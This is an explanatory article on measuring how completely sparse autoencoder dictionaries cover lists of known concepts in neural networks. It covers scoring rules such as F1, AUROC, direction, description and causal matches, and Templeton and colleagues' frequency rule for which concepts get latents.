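# Measuring how completely sparse dictionaries cover a list of known concepts

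## What a sparse dictionary is and what it means for it to cover a concept

A sparse dictionary breaks down a neural network's internal activity into a sum of a few pieces from a large fixed stock, which can hold from about a thousand pieces to tens of millions. Researchers hope that each piece stands for something a person can name, such as references to London or text in French. Nobody has an inventory of everything a network represents, so researchers check a dictionary's completeness against a list of concepts they already know about, and the coverage figure reports how many of those concepts the dictionary has a piece for.

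### Activations, directions and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still often study, the list has 768 entries. A list of $n$ numbers is a vector, which can be treated as a point in $n$-dimensional space.

Most work on dictionaries assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The activation is then $x \approx \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input and $w_i$ is its direction. Not every concept fits this assumption. For example, some models place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture.

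A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a capable language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks get around this limit by using almost perpendicular directions, of which a high-dimensional space has a great many. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

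Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two independent features, each present with probability $p$, share one dimension. The network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that assigns positive $h$ to the first feature and negative $h$ to the second makes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ it recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore causes little reconstruction error when features are rare, but only if the decoder is nonlinear.

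### The sparse autoencoder

The directions $w_i$ of a real model are unknown. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way to estimate them without labels. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, and researchers train it to rebuild activations from one place in the model:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

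The first line is the encoder. It turns $n$ numbers into $m$ numbers, usually with $m$ much larger than $n$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each of the $m$ hidden units is a latent. The number $z_j$ is the latent's activation on this input, and the column $d_j$ of the decoder matrix is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent fires on an input if $z_j > 0$. The width of the dictionary is $m$, and its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. Training minimises

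$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Some recipes drop the penalty and build the sparsity into $\sigma$. Many also add a small term that revives "dead" latents, ones that have stopped firing altogether.

The main designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

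- A ReLU dictionary sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that survive.
- A TopK dictionary, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest.
- A BatchTopK dictionary keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that $k$ is only an average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found some inputs using one latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
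- A JumpReLU dictionary, the design of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents directly.
- A Matryoshka dictionary, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses BatchTopK selection but adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, each made of the first so many latents, so that the early latents have to do a decent job without the later ones.

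A dictionary's trainers choose its width, so the width does not count what the model contains. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, of which roughly 65% were dead. On average, fewer than 300 fired on a token.

Papers use different terms. Templeton and colleagues call the hidden units "features". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for what the model itself operates on and "latent" for the learned direction that may or may not encode it. Separate words are useful because researchers dispute whether latents match features. A concept, by contrast, is a property that a person can name and label, such as "mentions London". A concept may match no feature if the model never needed it.

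### Scoring a latent against a label

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 snippets of text mention London, and that some latent fires on 80 snippets, 60 of them about London.

| | Mentions London | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 60 | 20 |
| Latent silent | 40 | 880 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that the latent catches, 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.67, and it is high only when both precision and recall are high. Plain accuracy would be misleadingly high at 94%, since a latent that never fires would get 90%.

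AUROC uses the strength of the activation and needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For the London latent it is about 0.79. AUROC does not depend on how rare the concept is. With ten times as many snippets that do not mention London, and the same rate of false alarms, AUROC stays at 0.79 but precision drops to 60/260, or 0.23, so the latent is wrong most of the times it fires.

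Two other tools recur. Cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A linear probe is a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, that researchers train on labeled data to predict a concept from the activation $x$. It can give each of the $n$ coordinates any weight. Probes predate SAEs in this field. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probes to 2016–2019, when researchers used them to look for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

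### Representation, preservation and coverage

In its basic form, coverage concerns only whether one latent in the dictionary stands for the concept. Whether the model represents the concept at all, and whether the dictionary's reconstruction preserves that information, are separate questions. The answers to the three can differ, so each needs its own evidence.

A linear probe on a model's activations is the usual evidence that the model represents a concept, and it is decent evidence but not conclusive in either direction. A probe can do badly on something the network stores almost perfectly, as with the two features sharing one dimension. Shi and colleagues point out that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of the input linearly readable, so a successful probe does not show that the trained network uses the property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*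 (2026) concludes that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the representation to be linear.

To test preservation, one can train the same probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, or on all the latents together. Since $\hat{x}$ is a linear function of the latents plus a constant, a linear probe can read anything from the full set of latents that it can read from the reconstruction. Another method is to put $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$ and see how much worse its predictions get. The result depends heavily on how the damage is measured. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 kept 98.2% of the model's performance, measured against the very low baseline of zeroing the activation. By their preferred measure, the same substitution left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

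A study in particle physics shows the three answers diverging in a single system. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained dictionaries on a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. The main dictionary had 1,024 latents for a 256-dimensional activation. A linear probe predicted how large the network's error on an event would be, with an AUROC of 0.925, so the information was there. The dictionary reproduced about 99.4% of the activation variance, and swapping in its reconstruction moved the estimated direction by an average of only 0.65°, against 56° for swapping in the mean activation. Yet no single latent passed the team's tests as a detector of large errors. (The 99.4% describes the activation as a whole, so it is indirect evidence that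 this particular signal survived.)

Other concepts did have latents in the same dictionary. One latent separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and much of that separation remained when the team compared only events with similar pulse counts, charge and direction. Depth in the detector had no latent at the final layer, but a dictionary trained on the second layer had one for it, with an AUROC of 0.986. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues rightly conclude that a concept missing from one dictionary may still be present in the model.

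Covering a concept with a latent also does not show that the model relies on the concept. Zeroing the bright-clean latent changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, about as much as zeroing unrelated latents that fire equally often.

### Why reconstruction error and sparsity are not enough

An SAE can, in principle, do well on both reconstruction error and L0 without having the right latents. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that allows one active latent per input, with latents packed densely through the whole space. It reconstructs every input perfectly and is as sparse as possible, but each latent stands for a single point, so none of them stands for a concept such as London.

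A less exotic argument comes from Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. Take a simplified linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions $W$, and rotate them by any orthogonal matrix $Q$. The reconstruction depends only on $WW^\top$, and $(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$, so it is unchanged on every input. The latents change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. Say the original pair had one latent for London and one for Paris. A 45° rotation gives the pair

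$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Now $z'_1$ responds equally to either city, and $z'_2$ is zero when a text mentions both equally strongly. A probe with access to both latents works as well as before, but the London concept is spread across the two instead of having its own latent.

A sparsity penalty partly prevents this. A text about London alone needs two active latents after the rotation and needed one before, so the penalty favours the original pair. However, using fewer active latents does not guarantee one latent per concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent for the word "short" and a latent for "starts with S". Since "short" always starts with S, the dictionary saves an active latent if the "starts with S" latent does not fire on that word. This makes the code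 sparser, but the "starts with S" latent then matches its concept less well. Lowering L0 can also do harm in itself, since an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features, as the full title of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) states.

Gupte and colleagues saw something like the rotation argument's case in practice. They trained the small language model Pythia-160M for five generations on its own output, fine-tuned the original dictionary on each generation, and compared the results with a control lineage trained on real text. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap in reconstruction. Probes using all the latents did about as well as in the control, but probes using only the single best latent still did worse. They found no such lasting loss in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, so good reconstruction only sometimes goes with concepts being concentrated in single latents.

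There is also a plain problem of averaging. Reconstruction scores weight each direction by its variance, and in many models one direction has nearly all of it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. If the top direction carries a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost exactly, the headline figure understates the error everywhere else by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B that factor was roughly 890. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance and missed 33% of the variance outside the top direction, which is where most nameable concepts would presumably have to live.

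*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial data, where the true directions are known, and reports some that explain about 70% of the variance but miss most of those directions. Among the more than 200 dictionaries in SAEBench, Matryoshka designs were slightly behind on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but best on five of the eight metrics, including several that test whether distinct concepts have distinct latents. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction would therefore have led to a worse one for separating concepts.

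### Why researchers use a list

A direct test of a dictionary would compare its latents with the model's true features, but no one knows those features for a trained language model. Karvonen and colleagues give this as the reason the field adopted sparsity as a proxy. A list of labelled concepts is a partial substitute for the true features. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification datasets, reasoning that if a good dictionary should contain a concept such as sentiment or the language of a text, one can look for it.

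For a list $C$ and a score $s(j,c)$ for how well latent $j$ matches concept $c$, coverage is then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_j\, s(j,c)$$

or, in the stricter version, the share of concepts whose best latent passes some threshold. A good deal hangs on the rule behind $s$, which might be F1, AUROC, the cosine with a known direction or something else.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A model's features may divide the subject matter differently from the labels, in which case a low score partly reflects the choice of list. A probe trained on the same labels identifies some of these cases. If it fails too, the missing latent is weak evidence against the dictionary. When the probe succeeds, as it did for the neutrino errors, the information was available to the dictionary but no single latent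 captured it.

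## Rules for deciding that a dictionary contains a concept

The score $s(j,c)$ in the coverage formula can rest on four kinds of evidence:

- **Activation match:** the latent fires on inputs where the concept is present and stays silent elsewhere.
- **Direction match:** the latent's decoder or encoder vector lies close to a vector that researchers obtained for the concept with labels, such as a probe's.
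- **Explanation match:** a written description of the latent names the concept.
- **Causal match:** changing the latent's activation changes the behaviour that depends on the concept.

A latent can pass one of these rules and fail another, so two studies can report different coverage for the same dictionary and concept list. Even within activation match, the choice of score can change which of two latents ranks higher.

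### Two latents for one rare concept

Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens carry the concept. Latent A fires on 60 of those and on 5 others. Latent B fires on all 100 and on 300 others, but its activation is higher on each of the 100 than on any of the 300.

| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, threshold zero | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Recall, threshold zero | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| F1, threshold zero | 0.73 | 0.40 |
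| F1, best threshold | 0.73 to 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with equal classes, threshold zero | 80% | 98% |

A is clearly the better latent by F1 at threshold zero, but B is better by the last three scores. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) lists as a limitation of F1 that a latent that fires on everything, but strongly only on the right examples, gets a low score even though its activation is very informative. Searching for the best threshold fixes that, but it also fits one more number to the labels, so the threshold has to be checked on fresh data. The dictionary itself doesn't apply this threshold, so B still adds some of its decoder direction to the reconstruction on those 300 other tokens.

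AUROC also has a limitation, because it depends only on the order of the activations and ignores how much they differ. Suppose B fires at strength 10 on the concept and at strength 1 on the other 300 tokens. The correlation between its activation and the label is 0.99. If the strengths are 2 and 1 instead, the correlation drops to 0.75, but AUROC is 1.0 in both cases.

The last row of the table is the most misleading one. On a test set with 100 concept tokens and 100 others, B fires on all of the first group and about 3 of the second, which gives 98% accuracy and a precision of 0.97. In the original text, only a quarter of its firings are correct. In general

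$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the rate of false alarms and $\pi$ is the concept's frequency. B's false-alarm rate is 3%, which is small next to a frequency of 50% but three times a frequency of 1%. For a rare concept, then, the false-alarm rate has to be well below the concept's own frequency, and a balanced test set has too few negative examples to measure a rate that low.

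Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 matching scores detect missing or extra labels. They took the correct label for a unit and either deleted a random half of the positive labels or doubled their number by adding positives at random. A usable score should drop noticeably in both tests. Only five did so reliably: F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity between activations and labels, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs with both the label and a firing, divided by the number with either). Accuracy failed both tests. AUROC and balanced accuracy each failed one, and which one they failed depended on whether the label was used to predict the firing or the reverse.

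Rare concepts caused most of the failures. Suppose a latent fires with equal strength on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and the concept occurs on only 50 of those 100 and nowhere else. The latent's F1 is 0.67, but its AUROC is 0.997.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score ranked the correct label above wrong ones for units whose function they already knew, such as a classifier's output neurons. Correlation did best at 0.88, while F1 reached 0.81 and AUROC about 0.77. They attribute the better results of continuous scores to the fact that a yes-or-no threshold discards information, which is the problem F1 has with latent B.

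### How close a match has to be

Counting the concepts a dictionary contains requires a threshold for deciding whether each one is present. Makelov and colleagues mostly use an F1 of 0.8, and they point out that an F1 of $\alpha$ guarantees that precision and recall are both at least $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, which is 0.67 at that threshold. A high threshold matters more for common concepts than for rare ones, because a latent that fires on every input gets an F1 of 0.67 for a concept present in half of the inputs, but only 0.02 for a concept present in 1% of them.

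Counting the concepts whose best F1 reaches a threshold can rank dictionaries in the opposite order from averaging their best F1 scores. Suppose one dictionary has a best F1 of 0.95 for five of ten concepts and 0.15 for the other five, while another has 0.75 for all ten. The second has the higher average (0.75 versus 0.55), but at a threshold of 0.8 the first covers half the list and the second covers none of it. At a threshold of 0.7, the second covers the whole list. Partial matches raise the average even though they may be useless, and a count with a threshold of 0.8 makes no distinction between an F1 of 0.79 and a complete miss.

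There is some causal evidence on where a bar might go. Makelov and colleagues took the latents above a given F1, gave them the values they would have had on a prompt with a different name, left the other latents alone, and checked whether GPT-2 small then predicted the new name. This worked well with a cut-off of 0.6 and noticeably worse at 0.7 and 0.8. Some latents that a strict bar would discard were therefore doing part of the work. (That is one task in one small model, so 0.6 is hardly a universal constant.)

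A rule must also specify whether one latent can count for two concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches each labelled attribute to the latent with the highest F1, so two attributes can share a latent. If two concepts never occur together, a latent's precisions for them sum to at most 1, so at least one of its two F1 scores is at most 2/3. Requiring an F1 of at least 0.8 for each concept therefore prevents one latent from counting for both, but averaging F1 across concepts does not.

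Then there is breadth. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and define three increasingly strict matches:

- **Detection:** the latent, or a group of latents firing together, covers every example of the concept, whatever else it covers.
- **Separation:** it covers those examples and no others in the data.
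- **Approximation:** it also fits the concept closely in the surrounding activation space, where the data may have no examples at all.

At threshold zero, latent B detects the concept and latent A does not. Neither latent separates the concept, but A comes closer, with 45 tokens on the wrong side compared with 300 for B. Approximation matters for inputs unlike the test data, because a latent can separate the concept perfectly on the test set and still fire across a large region that contains no test data but where new inputs may fall.

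A latent in a ReLU dictionary fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept only if such a boundary exists between the concept's examples and all the others. Zhang and colleagues show that no single latent of this kind can perfectly separate a concept surrounded by other data. Several latents firing together may still pick it out, since each can exclude a different part of the surrounding data, but a rule that requires a single latent would count the concept as missing.

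The list of permitted concepts matters as much as the score threshold. When Makelov and colleagues labelled latents in a task about people's names, they allowed a label to be a single name or a union of up to ten. If all names are equally common, a latent that fires for exactly ten of them has an F1 of 1.0 for the union and 0.18 for any one of them. The latent is interpretable, but a coverage test for "Mary" should not count it. Evaluators have to decide how broad a match may be before they look at the latents, because otherwise nearly any latent will match something.

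### Matching by direction

Direction match compares vectors, usually by cosine similarity. It needs no firing threshold, but it requires choosing which vectors to compare. The encoder vector determines which activations turn the latent on, and a probe's weights are likewise used to read the concept from activations, so it is natural to compare the probe with the encoder. The difference between the average activation with and without the concept is closer to what a decoder vector represents. Direction match also needs a baseline, because two random vectors in a 64-dimensional space have a cosine of about 1/8 in magnitude.

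Makelov and colleagues describe useful dictionaries that would fail this test. Suppose a dictionary represents "Mary" as a large vector for female names plus a small correction specific to Mary. The correction latent fires exactly when the name is Mary, so it would pass a test that compares activations. But if the gender vector is three times as long as the correction and perpendicular to it, the cosine between the correction and the full vector for Mary is only 0.32.

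In another of their examples, each latent stands for a pair of names, and each name belongs to two pairs. Adding a name's two latents gives roughly the right vector, but each latent alone has a cosine of about 0.71 with that vector (if the two latents are perpendicular and equally long). Each latent also fires for a second name, which halves its precision. Makelov and colleagues report that their trained SAEs resembled this overlapping design more than any other they considered.

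Errors also occur in the other direction, when a decoder vector matches a feature but its latent never activates for that feature. Shi and colleagues describe a controlled toy experiment by Bal (2026) with 22 features whose matched decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.90. For 2 of the 22, the encoder never activated the latent when the feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, the number rose to as many as 17.

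Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, make the general case for measuring directions and activations separately. They compared SAEs for image models with concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that predict a set of human-labelled concepts and use them to reach an answer. They also tried a looser test called coverage, which measures how much of a concept's vector can be rebuilt by combining decoder directions with non-negative weights. On ImageNet pictures processed by the vision model DINOv2, an untrained dictionary scored 0.87 on coverage and a trained one scored 0.01. However, the trained dictionary's activations predicted the labelled concepts' activations much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.27. Combinations of enough random vectors can approximate almost any vector, so a direction match means little unless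 the test limits how many latents can be combined.

### Matching by description

In an explanation match, a person or a language model looks at inputs where a latent fires strongly and writes a description of the latent. A concept counts as covered if one of these descriptions names it. The entity search in the next section uses human ratings for this kind of judgement.

Latents A and B would both pass. The strongest examples of each are mostly or entirely cases of the concept, so the description would name it correctly without revealing A's 40 misses or B's 300 weak false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who sees only the dogs and the cat, which make the unit fire, will accept "animal" as readily as "pet". Intersection over union distinguishes the two descriptions,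 with a score of 0.5 for "animal" and 1.0 for "pet".

Adding random inputs to those that activate a latent most strongly does not necessarily help. Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on 25 top examples and 25 random ones, a common way to reduce labelling, and found that it no longer dropped reliably when they added wrong labels. For a rare concept, 25 random inputs will usually include no cases where the concept is present but the latent is inactive.

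A search of latents' descriptions can also miss concepts that a dictionary does have. Zhang and colleagues show that matching concepts to latents can give different pairs from matching latents to concepts. In their example, a search for latents that cover tigers returns three, but one of them also covers cars and would be accurately described as "tigers and cars". Whether that latent counts as covering "tiger" depends on the direction of the search. A search for "London" will also miss a London latent if its description is as vague as "British place names".

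### Matching by effect

Of the four rules, only causal match concerns what the model does with the latent. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often it agrees with activation match. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of the language models Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They projected each latent's decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary to list the 20 tokens that the latent most promotes. They then computed two scores. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in that list. For the output score, they amplified the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measured how far the listed tokens rose in the model's predictions.

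Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One early latent fired on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A later latent that promoted the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it at a well-chosen strength made the model produce coherent text about a girl's hair.

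The choice of rule matters in practice because someone who wants to detect a concept would select quite different latents from someone who wants to produce it. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards a concept, Arad and colleagues found that dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 raised Gemma-2 9B's result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

A causal match also depends on which behaviour one measures. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports, anecdotally, that some latents with a strong effect on a linear probe had no similar effect on the model's generated text. Later sections cover other causal checks, which edit facts about named places and people (the RAVEL benchmark) or alter an attribute in an image.

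A concept can fail a causal test even if the dictionary has a latent for it. The model may represent the concept without using it for the behaviour under test, or other components may compensate for the intervention. GPT-2 small compensates in this way on the task Makelov and colleagues chose, so they intervened on whole groups of components at once.

### A supervised dictionary as a reference

A low score for an SAE on a causal test is hard to interpret alone, since the test might be too demanding for any dictionary. Makelov and colleagues therefore used labels to build a dictionary and gave it the same tests. Their task is indirect-object identification, in which GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found 26 attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that are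 mostly responsible for this behavior, and which facts they use: the indirect object's name (IO), the repeated subject's name (S), and which name comes first (Pos).

Each value of each attribute gets one vector, which is the average activation $a$ of a head on prompts with that value minus the overall average. For Mary as the indirect object,

$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO=Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

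and the reconstruction of any prompt's activation is

$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

so exactly three entries are active each time. If no linear probe could beat a constant guess about an attribute, its vectors would shrink to zero with enough data. The construction therefore also checks whether the head represents the attribute linearly.

The three tests mostly rely on the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the subject's name. It averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model.

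1. **Sufficiency.** Put $\hat{a}$ in place of $a$ and see what share of the logit difference survives.
2. **Necessity.** Keep only the average activation and the reconstruction error, $\mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat{a})$. If the dictionary captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as using the average activation alone.
3. **Control.** Change Mary to another name by subtracting one vector and adding another. Then check whether the model's next token is the same as when it gets the real activation from a prompt with the new name.

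The supervised dictionary passed all three tests. The control test has to be adapted for SAEs, because no latent is labeled "IO=Mary". Makelov and colleagues let an algorithm remove one latent and add another to get as close as possible to the target activation, regardless of what the latents meant. In a stricter version, the algorithm had to pick the latents with the highest F1 for the old and new names. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed latent accounted for. Without that check, a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of names and order would score very well, because swapping one latent would replace the entire activation.

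SAEs trained only on prompts from this task did well on sufficiency and necessity. On control, the standard ReLU design was markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, came close to the supervised dictionary, especially when the algorithm could choose freely. A baseline SAE with its decoder frozen at random values did much worse. General SAEs, trained on ordinary web text, did worse than the task-specific ones on every test.

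Part of this gap may come from tuning rather than from general training missing the concepts. Shi and colleagues note that they searched more training settings for the task-specific SAEs, because general ones take more compute to train. The general SAEs in this comparison also used the older ReLU design. However, Makelov and colleagues tested general TopK SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories, and changing up to eight latents still did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors.

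Even the task-specific SAEs had gaps in coverage. In one attention head that uses both names, up to 85% of indirect-object names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5, but at most about 10% of subject names did, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The vectors for subject names were somewhat shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect-object vectors in the activations, SAEs trained on the modified activations found more subject names. So a stronger concept can keep an SAE from finding a weaker one in the same place, even when the model uses both.

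The Pos attribute had a different problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs split it among ten or more latents, each covering a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning. In a toy version with two clusters of data, a dictionary with many latents achieved a lower training loss than the ideal dictionary with two latents, even with unlimited data. No single latent matched the attribute well, even though the training objective had worked as designed.

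### Ordering the rules by strength

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, and these help to show how much a match of each kind establishes:

1. **Representation:** something can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them.
2. **Accessibility:** a decoder of a stated type can recover its value to a stated accuracy.
3. **Identification:** the method has found the feature's own direction, apart from order, sign and scale.
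4. **Functional substitution:** the model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the activation.
5. **Causal deployment:** intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the account correctly predicts the results of changes that played no part in fitting it.

Explanation match ranks lowest on this scale, since a description that fits the strongest firings may describe the rest poorly. An activation match with high precision and high recall reaches level 2, using a decoder restricted to one latent and one threshold. Direction match is meant to reach level 3, but in a trained model the probe's vector is only an estimate of the feature, so agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with a known direction in artificial data. A causal match reaches level 5 if the change acts through the pathway in question. Sufficiency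 is a level 4 test of the whole dictionary, not of any one concept. None of the four rules reaches level 6.

Meeting a higher level does not guarantee meeting the lower ones. The "hair" latent changes the output as expected but would fail an activation match. Conversely, many latents in the general SAEs for the indirect-object task had an F1 above 0.8 for a name, a position or a combination of these, but noticeably changing GPT-2 small's predictions required changing a large number of latents.

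## Searching for named places, people and chemical elements

Explanation match is the weakest of the four rules, but it is easy to apply to a long list of names because it needs no labelled text. In a May 2024 study of "feature completeness", Templeton and colleagues used it to check how completely their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered families of concepts, such as the world's major cities. They also produced a rule of thumb for how many latents a dictionary needs before it is likely to have one for a concept of a given rarity.

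### How the search worked

The search had three steps for each name on a list:

1. Give Sonnet a short prompt that ends with the name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents fire on the last token.
2. Take the five latents with the highest activations and have Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
3. Have a person judge whether any of the five explanations specifically gives the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

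The third step requires a line between explanations that count and those that don't, which Templeton and colleagues illustrate with Feynman. An explanation that reads "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" does not count, but it barely counts if "such as" is replaced with "especially". They add that most cases were much clearer.

The rule is therefore strict about latents that are broader than the concept and lenient about narrower ones. The leniency matters because wide dictionaries tend to split a concept among several latents. The smallest of the three dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Any of those eleven could count as covering San Francisco, even if it fires on only a small share of the mentions.

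The best-known result concerns the boroughs of London. Sonnet could list all of them when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, with about 34 million latents, the search found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 of 32).

Sonnet's list shows that the information is somewhere in the model, but not that it was in the activations used to train the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary on one layer, halfway through the model, and that layer may not represent every borough on the last token of its name. A linear probe for each borough, trained on the same layer, would have been better evidence. Without such probes, it is hard to know how much of the missing 40% is due to the dictionary.

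### The frequency rule

To find out which concepts get latents, Templeton and colleagues ran the search on chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names that have few other common meanings and vary widely in frequency. They then counted how often each name appears in text resembling the dictionaries' training data.

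The dictionary almost always had a latent for chemical elements that appear often in the text, and had none for those that appear rarely or never. The other categories followed the same pattern, with roughly the same threshold frequency in each. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

The threshold also followed a simple rule. If a dictionary has $N$ live latents, a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency is slightly below $1/N$. For the largest dictionary, $N$ is about 12 million, so

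$$\frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 83 mentions per billion tokens. A vegetable with 1,000 mentions per billion tokens is well above that and probably has a latent. One with five mentions probably does not. The same arithmetic for all three dictionaries gives:

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | Mentions per billion tokens at $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
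| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

The true 50% points are a little lower than the values in the last column. When Templeton and colleagues divided out the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, each rising in an S-shape with the logarithm of frequency. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but its threshold is only about four and a half times lower because only live latents count and many of its latents are dead.

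If the rule extrapolates, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents, or a width of nearly three billion if 65% of all latents are dead. The training data would probably have to grow as well. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the number of training tokens has to rise in proportion to $N$. Training compute scales with width times the number of training steps, so reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features.

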